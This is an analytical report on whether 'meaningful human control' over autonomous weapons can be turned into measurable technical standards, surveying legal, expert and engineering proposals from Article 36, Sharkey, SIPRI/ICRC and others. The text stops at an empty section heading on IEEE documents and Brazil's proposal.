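# Can "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons become measurable technical standards?

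## What "meaningful human control" means and why lawyers disagree about it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Some weapons already come close. The Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome are highly automatic defenses against missiles and rockets. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, attacks without a person approving the specific target. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep substantive control over the attacks such weapons carry out. Since 2013, campaigners, diplomats and military lawyers have argued about how much control is enough, and about whether anyone can define it precisely enough for an engineer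 to design to it and a tester to check it.

Many discussions start from "the loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the weapon needs human approval for each action. With a person on the loop, it acts by itself while somebody watches and can veto its actions. With people out of the loop (some writers say "off the loop"), nobody approves or supervises its actions after activation, so people influence them only through the programming and the decision to launch.

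Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in the decision process but reveal very little about what that person knows. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compared a trained and informed operator who monitors and approves every action with an untrained one who pushes a button each time a red light comes on. Both are in the loop, but Crootof called the second a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat.

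### From a London campaign to a draft treaty

The phrase first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a small disarmament group named after a treaty article on new weapons. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought the ministry's doctrine called it into question, and asked the government to explain what "human control" meant. The group wrote that some human always sets certain parameters of a mission, and that this alone is not enough.

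The group wanted human control over "individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was selected as a target, and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who planned and launched it must be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several target objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each required a separate, timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

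In the paper, Article 36 made two demands about measurement that are hard to reconcile. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting the parameters of automatic weapons, such as which sensor readings count as a target, or where and for how long the sensors may search. An engineer could specify these parameters. But Article 36 also criticised the ministry for treating proportionality as a problem for software testing. Proportionality is the rule in international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in war) against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Article 36 wrote in a footnote that nobody can explain where the tipping point lies, and that finding it takes a moral judgment.

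Heather Roff worked on meaningful human control with Article 36's Richard Moyes from 2014. She later recalled in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate. This is one colleague's memory of private remarks, but Roff and Moyes (2016) were nearly as frank in public. They wrote in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the control they want.

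Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign that began in 2013 with Article 36 among its founders, then proposed a treaty based on meaningful human control. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) proposes covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs. States would accept a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature cannot be used with such control, and possibly all weapons that select people as targets. For all other weapons the treaty covers, they would take on positive duties, which might include minimum standards of reliability or limits on time and area. The campaign left negotiators to set the figures.

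The object of control had shifted from individual attacks to "the use of force", a term broad enough to include policing. UNIDIR had warned in 2014 that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack.

### What a measurable standard needs

"Measurable" is also ambiguous. In this report, a standard is measurable if it has a quantity, a pass mark, a test procedure and someone to judge the result. This working definition borrows from ordinary product safety, and no weapons treaty contains it.

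A quantity is something that can be measured or counted, such as a lawnmower's noise in decibels, rather than a description such as "quiet." The pass mark is the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable results. In the European Union, for example, a car tire needs at least 1.6 millimeters of tread. A test procedure specifies how to take the measurement, so that two laboratories get the same answer. To test a bicycle helmet, technicians put it on a dummy head with a sensor inside, drop it onto an anvil at a set speed and record the deceleration. The judge is someone with the authority to accept or reject the result. An inspector can keep an elevator closed by refusing a certificate, even if the company that built it is satisfied.

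Legislators chose the tire rule's minimum tread depth of 1.6 millimeters. Engineers can measure how grip on a wet road falls as tread wears down, but those measurements don't determine where to set the limit. A standard can therefore include a political decision and still be measurable. The serious obstacles would be having no quantity that tracks what people care about, or no judge whom others accept.

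The requirements in Article 36's 2013 paper are hard to measure. An inspector could check whether a weapon needs a positive human action before it attacks, but the paper also requires "adequate" information, which has no unit, and it proposed no test for adequacy.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists this duty alongside the treaty's articles on distinction (telling military targets from civilians), proportionality and precautions in attack, which are among the rules a reviewer must apply. Crootof noted that many lawyers think customary international law imposes the duty even on states outside the treaty.

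But each state reviews its own weapons, and in 2013 Britain kept its reviews secret. The campaigners reasonably argued that if Britain regards human involvement as necessary for a weapon to pass, its reviewers must have some definition of it, and that without one it is hard to see how they can review weapons properly.

Roff thinks that a legal review and a check on human control assess different things, since the review only establishes whether forces can use the weapon in accordance with IHL. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that machine-learning systems change unpredictably during deployment, which makes any earlier review meaningless. That objection is strong for weapons that keep learning in the field, but much weaker for systems whose software is frozen after the review.

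### The uses of vagueness

Crootof argues that "meaningful human control" became popular because it is vague. One government could take it to mean informed approval of every action, another the power to veto an action, and a third good programming, and all of them could declare their support. More detailed definitions did not end the disagreement, because once experts wrote that operators must make "informed" decisions with "sufficient" information and proper training, states could argue about those words instead.

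Crootof saw some benefits in this vagueness. International law depends on consent, and states often find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and work out what it means later. A vague term can also cover technology developed after it was drafted. Existing weapons law already includes such terms. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and both rules are clear in extreme cases but open to good-faith dispute in between. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate.

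The landmine example offers limited reassurance because practice under the vague rule did not settle that dispute. Campaigners won their ban in 1997 through a separate treaty with a much more specific definition, which the United States did not join.

Crootof proposed limiting the term's vagueness by treating existing IHL as an "interpretive floor". Whatever meaningful human control comes to mean, it must not weaken the requirements of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Crootof was criticizing a 2014 proposal from a group of robotics and arms control experts, which required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Applied strictly, those requirements would outlaw many ordinary weapons, including catapults, because a stone can't be recalled after launch. Crootof also imagined a commander choosing between a precision-guided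 munition and a bomber with a human pilot. The munition will often be safer for both sides, so a definition that favored the bomber for its greater human control would be a bad one.

This is a persuasive way to rule out bad definitions, but it does not specify how much control is enough, and it relies on a body of law that campaigners consider part of the problem. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that states designed the fundamental rules of IHL for humans to implement, when they could not have envisioned full autonomy. A finding that an attack was proportionate normally presupposes that somebody weighed the harm against the advantage. If nobody did, it is not obvious what the legal minimum consists of.

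Roff and Moyes worried more specifically about what counts as one attack. The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but no rule fixes in practical terms how far apart the targets of one attack may be, or how long it may last. If a commander could treat a week-long search across a province as a single attack, one legal judgment at the start would cover every strike in it, and the commander could claim full compliance. Roff and Moyes therefore wanted human judgment on each attack at the tactical level, and a general order from higher up would not be enough. They seem to have the stronger argument here, because how well Crootof's floor protects civilians depends on how much is counted as one attack.

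### Control before the attack

More recent critics doubt that human control should be judged at the moment of attack. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the phrase has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). "Meaningful human control" is not a recognized military term. Some supporters use it to mean a moral imperative, some an operational test, and others a way to secure compliance with the law. The elements states have proposed at the UN mix broad aims, such as respect for IHL, with technical features, such as the ability to change a system's mission.

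They also treat very different machines alike. A munition may choose its target and be impossible to call back, but responsibility is fairly easy to trace because a human activated it. Software that plans operations in place of a human staff leaves a long gap between any human decision and the final strike. Zamani asked whether the requirement forbids such software or only calls for an off switch. Requiring a live link can also backfire, as the remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot frequently malfunctioned in Syria.

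Zamani concluded that human control works better as a "structural framework" than as a battlefield test, and that people should keep authority over the rules, the weapon reviews and the safeguards that come before deployment. The examples are good evidence against a single threshold for everything from a munition to planning software, but weaker evidence against separate thresholds for each type of weapon.

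Lena Trabucco, another legal scholar, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, she divided control among three groups of people. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen, and a system trained on unrepresentative data may repeatedly misidentify targets. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and can confine it to one area, one class of military objective or a limited period. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary. They get tired, trust the machine too much and cannot keep up with its speed, though people in public debate treat them as the main safeguard. In some ways, Trabucco wrote, operators have the least control of anyone involved.

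Area, duration and error rates on test data can all be measured, and a reviewer can examine them before anyone fires. But controlling these may not meet the original demand, because a weapon could have excellent training data and a tight operating area and still carry out an attack that no human considered. Article 36 said in 2013 that setting parameters was clearly not sufficient. Roff and Moyes accepted that control has layers before, during and after the fighting, but they did not treat the early layers as a substitute for judgment over the attack itself.

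Trabucco left open whether states could agree on common standards for testing. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing "control" with "command", arguing that direct oversight of a system's actions is in tension with the autonomy that makes the system useful. That may be true, but direct oversight was much of what campaigners were asking for.

### Does a legal standard have to be measurable?

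Supporters of the phrase answer the charge of vagueness by noting that lawyers routinely apply standards without numbers. A court can find that a driver failed to take reasonable care without measuring care in units. UNIDIR observed that treaties use "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a question-and-answer paper for the campaign, Docherty (2020) cited the rule that makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates under their "effective command and control", and the tests of "effective control" and "overall control" that lawyers use to assign responsibility in war. Such terms become clearer over time through judgments, commentaries and the positions governments take.

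Zamani used the same two tests of control to argue the opposite. Lawyers developed the tests to decide when a state is responsible for the conduct of private groups, and the tests fit badly when applied to an individual's guilt for aiding a crime. Docherty's precedents show that "control" can have legal force without a numerical definition, but not that an operator or designer could work from the term.

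Proportionality is the closest comparison, and researchers have tested how well people apply it. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked experts, military officers and laypeople to make proportionality decisions. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the sample included 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 officers. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the factors that ought to matter. But the experts did not reasonably converge on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the results, concluded that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

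The comparison with proportionality therefore only partly helps the supporters' case. Proportionality works as a legal rule because it directs trained people to the right considerations and rules out extreme cases, but those people still disagree widely about hard cases. A rule requiring meaningful human control without numerical thresholds could probably work as well as proportionality does, but not better.

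Courts and engineers also apply the standard at different times. A court reviews one past decision and can ask the commander what she knew. An engineer has to settle the design years earlier, for attacks nobody has yet imagined, and cannot work out from the word "reasonable" how many seconds to allow for a veto. A design requirement therefore has to be measurable, even though a legal standard does not. Crootof accepted in a footnote that the standard would need significantly more precision before anyone could apply it at the design level.

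A broad legal standard and a measurable rule can coexist. A driver must take reasonable care and also have 1.6 millimeters of tread, and good tires are no defense to a charge of careless driving. The campaign's proposal allows for both, since it treats no single component of control as sufficient. The 1997 landmine treaty already contains a checkable rule about control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that the treaty bans mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote command. An inspector can tell the two types apart by examining how the mine works. The rule is crude, however, and does not require the soldier to understand what is in front of her when she detonates the mine.

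Finer measures of human control are hard to justify. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores control on five dimensions, including how well a state can predict the system's actions and whether it has time to intervene, and sets a pass mark. But the paper reports finding no published basis for the relative weights of those dimensions, and it describes the pass mark as a normative choice that no court has adopted. Tire regulators also chose their threshold, but they could measure grip first, and nobody has comparable measurements for human control.

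Conceptual arguments can establish that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not control in any sense worth protecting, and that a demand for control is incomplete until someone specifies what must be controlled. Experiments are needed to show how long an operator needs to understand a target and whether a better screen would help. Experiments could also inform decisions about how large an area and how many hours may count as one attack, but Roff and Moyes expected the limits themselves to be political, and the legal arguments so far give little reason to think they were wrong.

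## Expert criteria for human control

Roboticists, lawyers and military researchers have tried to break human control into parts that somebody could check. They relied mostly on legal argument, workshops, interviews and older research on people who supervise machines. Their lists overlap a good deal, but they disagree about whether to set a minimum level of control and whose control should count.

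### Five levels of supervision

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from engineering research on supervising machines. Sharkey then chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars, and wrote the paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The scale runs from most to least human control:

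1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software picks the target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.
5. Software picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal because the person in command knows the target area at the time of the attack, can react to changes and has time to weigh the likely harm. Choosing from a list of targets could be acceptable if operators deliberate, but a hurried operator may take whichever target the software ranks first. Sharkey called the other three levels unacceptable. Sharkey argued against mere approval by citing an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's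 recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

Sharkey objects to a short veto window because people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, suppressing doubt and inventing a story to fit the little they can see. An operator may mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or judge a man firing a gun to be hostile without having time to notice the wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey also objects that a weapon with a veto window attacks unless somebody stops it, which undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians. A longer window would reduce the time pressure, but the weapon would still fire by default, so no window length would fully resolve both objections.

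A measurable standard needs a quantity, a pass mark, a test procedure and a judge. Sharkey's scale clearly supplies the pass mark, since levels 3 to 5 fail. An inspector could also examine the software to see whether it waits for approval or only allows a veto. But the level does not measure what the operator understands. Sharkey added five conditions to cover this, including "full contextual and situational awareness", "sufficient time for deliberation" and a means of rapidly aborting the attack, but did not specify how many seconds are sufficient or how to test awareness. The conditions closely resemble the 2014 proposal that Crootof criticized, and a catapult would fail both.

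### Matching the level to the weapon

Applying Sharkey's line to every weapon would require states to forbid missile defenses such as Iron Dome from firing by themselves under human supervision, a use no government has seriously challenged at the UN. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini kept the five levels but stopped looking for one level to suit every weapon. ICRAC published one version of their model as a working paper (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019).

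*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives the fullest version of these criteria. It argues that human control should stop a malfunction from killing civilians, leave somebody legally answerable for a crime, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. It then proposes "if-then" rules to connect these purposes to particular weapons. The "if" part describes the mission (defensive or offensive, against people or objects, against known targets or ones that turn up), the place (above all, whether civilians may be there) and how the weapon works. The "then" part names a level of control.

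By default, every weapon would need level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions for specific weapons and uses:

- An operator's approval (level 3) would be enough for an attack on a target that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It would also be enough for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Somebody must still check there whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering.
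- Supervision with a veto (level 4) would be enough for defenses that fire only at incoming objects, such as Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS.
- Full autonomy (level 5) would be ruled out unless the limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would all count in favor of levels 1 and 2. The Harpy, for example, can search for radars for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Britain's Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator, who must already believe that the box contains a valid target because the missile can't loiter. Amoroso and Tamburrini still refused to make an exception, because the missile selects which object to hit. They added that an earlier Brimstone, which had only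 this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick targets with a laser.

Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore accept, for some uses, two levels that Sharkey rejects. Their case is strong for missile defense, where the target is an unmanned rocket. It is weaker for approval of planned strikes, because an operator who expects only to confirm a plan is prone to automation bias. To counter this, Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on training and on systems that can explain their suggestions. But in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), they conceded that engineers could not yet make the more advanced learning systems explainable enough.

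The model goes further toward a measurable standard than Sharkey's scale because it specifies who decides on exceptions. A government that wanted one would have to notify other states, give its reasons and get their agreement. Under national weapon reviews, by contrast, criteria can differ between countries and change within one. Amoroso and Tamburrini noted that senior American officials may override the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy. Some of the model's conditions are easy to check, such as whether a weapon fires only at rockets, but others are not. For example, Amoroso and Tamburrini never defined how orderly a "sufficiently structured" environment has to be.

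### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its operator

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) does not rank weapons by level. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues wrote it for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which held a two-day workshop there in June 2019. The participants worked through invented but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air, while the organizers varied conditions such as the presence of civilians, the type of target, the sensors and the communication link. The authors then drew their own conclusions, which did not bind the participants.

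They sorted control measures into three groups. Controls on the weapon's use restrict what it may attack, where and for how long, for example by limiting it to attacking tanks and shutting it down after a set time. Controls on the environment keep people who should not be harmed out of the area, as when a navy declares an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft. Controls through human-machine interaction let an operator watch the weapon and cancel an attack. UNIDIR (2022) described all three as widely accepted ways of limiting these weapons, and the ICRC (2022) made similar limits the basis of its position on a treaty.

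The three kinds of control can partly compensate for one another. For example, if an enemy may jam the radio link, the operator's veto is unreliable, so the military needs a narrower target list and a fail-safe that stops the weapon when it leaves its area. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that probably no single combination suits every situation, though most situations would need all three kinds. They wanted "strict constraints" on how long a weapon operates but proposed no maximum time or area. Their overall test, whether the user has "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects, has no unit of measurement.

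Boulanin and colleagues date an attack from the weapon's activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits its target profile (the sensor readings it treats as a target) is in danger. Some lawyers hold that an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, which would mean a weapon could search for a week before any attack began. Any time limit needs a defined starting point, or two inspectors could time the same mission and get different answers.

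The one formula in their report comes from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied how many people it takes to operate robots safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of people needed, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and a hundred such drones need 201, which would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm. An auditor could easily check the staffing, but the formula doesn't measure whether those people are paying attention. Boulanin and colleagues used the formula to show that one supervisor is too few and did not propose it as a legal minimum.

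They also saw a weakness in any scale of levels. If operators approve the software's choices without scrutiny, a weapon at Sharkey's level 2 or 3 is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading as" a remote-controlled one. Two identical weapons could therefore be rated differently because of how their crews behave, so inspectors have to watch people use the weapon as well as examine its hardware and software. Boulanin and colleagues recommend user trials before a military buys a weapon, to find out whether operators can follow what it is doing, but they don't specify a pass mark.

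### Control by design and control in use

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) distinguished between what engineers build and what soldiers do. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes iPRAW as an independent scientific panel of engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel, with funding from the German foreign ministry. The panel advised the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body that has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017.

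In a statement to the GGE, iPRAW defined human control as situational understanding plus options for intervention, both in the design of a weapon and in its use. Control by design could include a screen that shows the target area and a switch that aborts the attack. Control in use also requires someone who is watching the screen and has the time and authority to use the switch. ICRAC welcomed the distinction but added that responsibility ultimately lies in the specific context of use, so a careless operator is still responsible even if the weapon is well designed.

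The panel expects different levels of understanding for different missions. Before a counterattack on the source of enemy fire, somebody has to understand the situation at that place and make a legal judgment, even if a machine with the same functions would need a different type of control elsewhere. iPRAW therefore considered the debate over where automation ends and autonomy begins a distraction, and urged the GGE to describe minimum requirements for human control instead.

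An operator's ability to intervene is easier to test than their understanding. The ICRC (2019) split this ability into awareness of the situation, enough time and a working mechanism, such as a radio link. Engineers can measure the time and the link. If a weapon shows its chosen target 20 seconds before it fires, and a command takes two seconds to arrive, the operator has at most 18 seconds to look, think and press the switch. Only experiments with operators can establish whether that is enough, because it depends on how quickly people can recognize a mistake.

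National weapon reviews are an obvious place for such checks, and Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) lists questions for the reviewers. Reviewers should ask whether the area and period of operation are small enough for a commander to judge what may happen there, and how many times the weapon could use force after one activation. They should also ask which other objects, including people, might fit the target profile, what information the weapon sends back, and whether the commander can switch it off. A software change should trigger a new review because it can alter human control without visibly changing the weapon.

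A reviewer could build most of a test plan from these questions and support the answers with performance data from realistic trials. But nearly all of the questions depend on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", and Article 36 acknowledged that its framework "does not indicate clear lines". Its reason, similar to the one Boulanin and colleagues gave, is that a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter mission than one with a narrow profile. Article 36 also insisted that reviews are not enough by themselves. Without an international duty to ensure human control, reviewers would have no legal basis for asking these questions.

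### Control across the targeting cycle

The researcher Merel Ekelhof thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong moment. Militaries work through a targeting cycle that runs from setting objectives through planning and attack to assessing the result. Ekelhof studied this cycle through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The objection appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that does not represent the organization's policy.

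Ekelhof's example is a routine F-16 strike on a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyze the law.

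Pressing a switch when a computer suggests it looks very much like what Article 36 had dismissed as inadequate, but several people had examined this target with care. A test of the pilot's last act alone would miss their work. Ekelhof concluded that control is "distributed" over many people, and that the better question is how a military organization ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. A test based on this view would have to cover the planning staff and their procedures as well as the cockpit.

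The F-16 example is less helpful for autonomous weapons because somebody in that example chose the particular compound. When a weapon searches an area for targets, an engineer may have defined the target profile, a planner the area and a commander the time limit, and an operator may have switched the weapon on. Each decision can be reasonable even though none of these people considered the truck that the weapon hits. Distributed control can thus leave nobody in control of a particular attack. It can also leave nobody to blame because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed out, everyone in such a chain can plead a limited role.

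Boulanin and colleagues, whose workshop Ekelhof attended, agreed that a military needs safeguards throughout the chain of command, but held that earlier human involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, because circumstances change after planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini raised the same objection to the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning. Such control may work for a target already located, but not for targets that appear during the mission.

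Ekelhof is right that a test confined to the operator would fail some careful operations, but the critics are right that a broader test must still cover each individual attack. An auditor could address both points by asking, for each strike, who last assessed that target, when, and with what information. The military could produce names, a time and a file for the F-16 strike, but it might be unable to name anyone for a weapon that found its own target hours after launch. The audit would not show that the assessment was good, but it would produce a record that outsiders could check, and it would not require the person who presses the switch to make every judgment.

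### Which criteria yield numbers

Some of the experts' criteria have natural units, and others depend on judgment even when testers can collect useful evidence.

| Criterion | What a tester could record | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Minutes or hours from activation to shutdown | The longest acceptable mission |
| Area | Square kilometers in which the weapon may attack | The largest acceptable area for a given place |
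| Number of engagements | Uses of force after one activation | How many attacks one human judgment can cover |
| Time to intervene | Seconds between a usable warning and the last chance to abort | How much time an operator needs |
| Understanding of the weapon | How often operators correctly predict its behavior in trials | What counts as adequate |
| Understanding of the context | What information the operator had, and how old it was | Whether the facts justified the attack |

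Sharkey's scheme and Amoroso and Tamburrini's set thresholds for the type of supervision. Both draw the main line between choosing a target and merely approving one, though Amoroso and Tamburrini let states agree on exceptions. Neither scheme gives a figure for any of the first four rows. Boulanin and colleagues and Article 36 list those quantities but decline to set limits. Ekelhof thinks meaningful human control could help mark the threshold of acceptable behavior but does not say where that threshold lies. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, found that IHL also prescribes no specific type or degree of intervention and requires only enough for people to meet their existing obligations.

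Governments could set different limits on duration and area for different situations, as they do for speed on highways and outside schools. The usual reason for declining to set limits, that everything depends on context, is therefore a good argument only against one limit for all weapons. A more serious difficulty is that duration and area are only proxies for whether the situation has changed since somebody last judged it. Suppose that civilians enter an area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8% during a ten-minute mission and about 99% during a nine-hour one. Yet nine hours on an empty stretch of sea might carry less risk than ten minutes near a market. A commander who knew the rate of arrivals could calculate a time limit from an acceptable risk, but in war the rate is often a guess, and someone would still have to decide what risk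 is acceptable.

Operators' understanding of context is harder to score than their predictions of what a weapon will do. Trials can measure how often those predictions match the weapon's behavior, but a judgment about context may have no correct answer to compare it with. For example, a tester can establish that an operator knew enemy troops had been in a house that morning and that the information was three hours old. But trained officers with the same information may disagree about whether destroying the house would still bring enough military advantage to justify the danger to its neighbors.

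## Engineering tests and drone use in Ukraine

An engineer can test whether a weapon behaves differently when the facts change, even when people don't agree on how to judge the context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, built a theory of control around this idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted requirements that designers could work from, and drew them from the philosophy of moral responsibility.

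John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may know he ought to go outside and help somebody, but his fear stops him, so his behavior does not respond to the reason. A brainwashed person's behavior may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers act, and adapted both conditions accordingly.

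### Tracking and tracing

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. For example, it must detect any children at the target without reporting children who are not there. If the presence of children gives the people behind the weapon a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire.

Good test scores do not show that a system satisfies the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Testing it on one such picture would have exposed the problem, but adding more pictures like the existing ones would not have.

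Testers could build pairs of scenes that differ in one respect, such as a truck alone and the same truck beside a school bus, and count how often a weapon's behavior changes as it should. That would provide a quantity to measure and a test procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for reliability, but they do not specify one. Testers would also need to know which differences should matter. People who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a weapon meets it, because they disagree about which norms the weapon should follow.

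The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, neither meets both requirements. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody meant to misuse it. A written exam could test the commander's knowledge of the weapon, but testing whether she feels responsible for what it does is much harder, and a signed form would not establish it.

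The theory does not fully support either side in the dispute over when control must happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a person must always decide shortly before each attack. They also reject the researcher Mark Roorda's suggestion that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough, since a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. Control in their sense does not guarantee lawful conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. A weapon that passed a perfect test of both conditions would therefore still need a legal review.

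### From philosophy to scores, on the road

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2021) translates the two conditions into four properties that a development team could work on. The team should define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. People and software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Nobody's responsibility should exceed their ability and authority to control the system. The software's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. An inspector could ask for documents on all four properties, but there is no unit for measuring whether representations are compatible.

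Researchers have gone furthest in quantifying meaningful human control with cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, explains that earlier work sorted a driver's reasons into layers: respecting the rules, getting home, overtaking, and steering. A car tracks the driver's reasons if its behavior fits all of them. For example, if the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way the driver considers smooth. Other researchers used this work to write a quantitative formula for controlling a vehicle. This is feasible because a car's sensors record acceleration and researchers can ask drivers what felt smooth.

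Tracing can also be scored. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a "cascade" model that breaks automated driving down into the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, then rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. It was designed for automated driving, not weapons. Calvert reports that, according to many participants, the long debate on autonomous weapons has produced no clear route to application. He also criticises a recent weapons framework for considering only the operator and not the other people who influence the system.

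Even for cars, it is unclear what a measure of human control should be validated against. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an experiment comparing two established ways of sharing control between driver and automation. It combined measurements of behavior with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts to find out which objective measures go along with a feeling of meaningful control. This is a sensible way to validate a measure of how control feels, but a weapons tester could not use that feeling as the benchmark, because people who trust a machine too much may feel firmly in control while they miss its errors.

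Applying these scores to weapons would require more than new data. Drivers and traffic authorities mostly agree that the car should arrive without hitting anyone, and every journey provides feedback. In war, the enemy tries to deceive the sensors, and the people with the strongest reasons against an attack are not the weapon's users. A designer who asks whether a weapon tracks "the relevant human reasons" must decide how the score should account for the reasons of civilians in the target area.

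### IEEE's documents and Brazil's proposal

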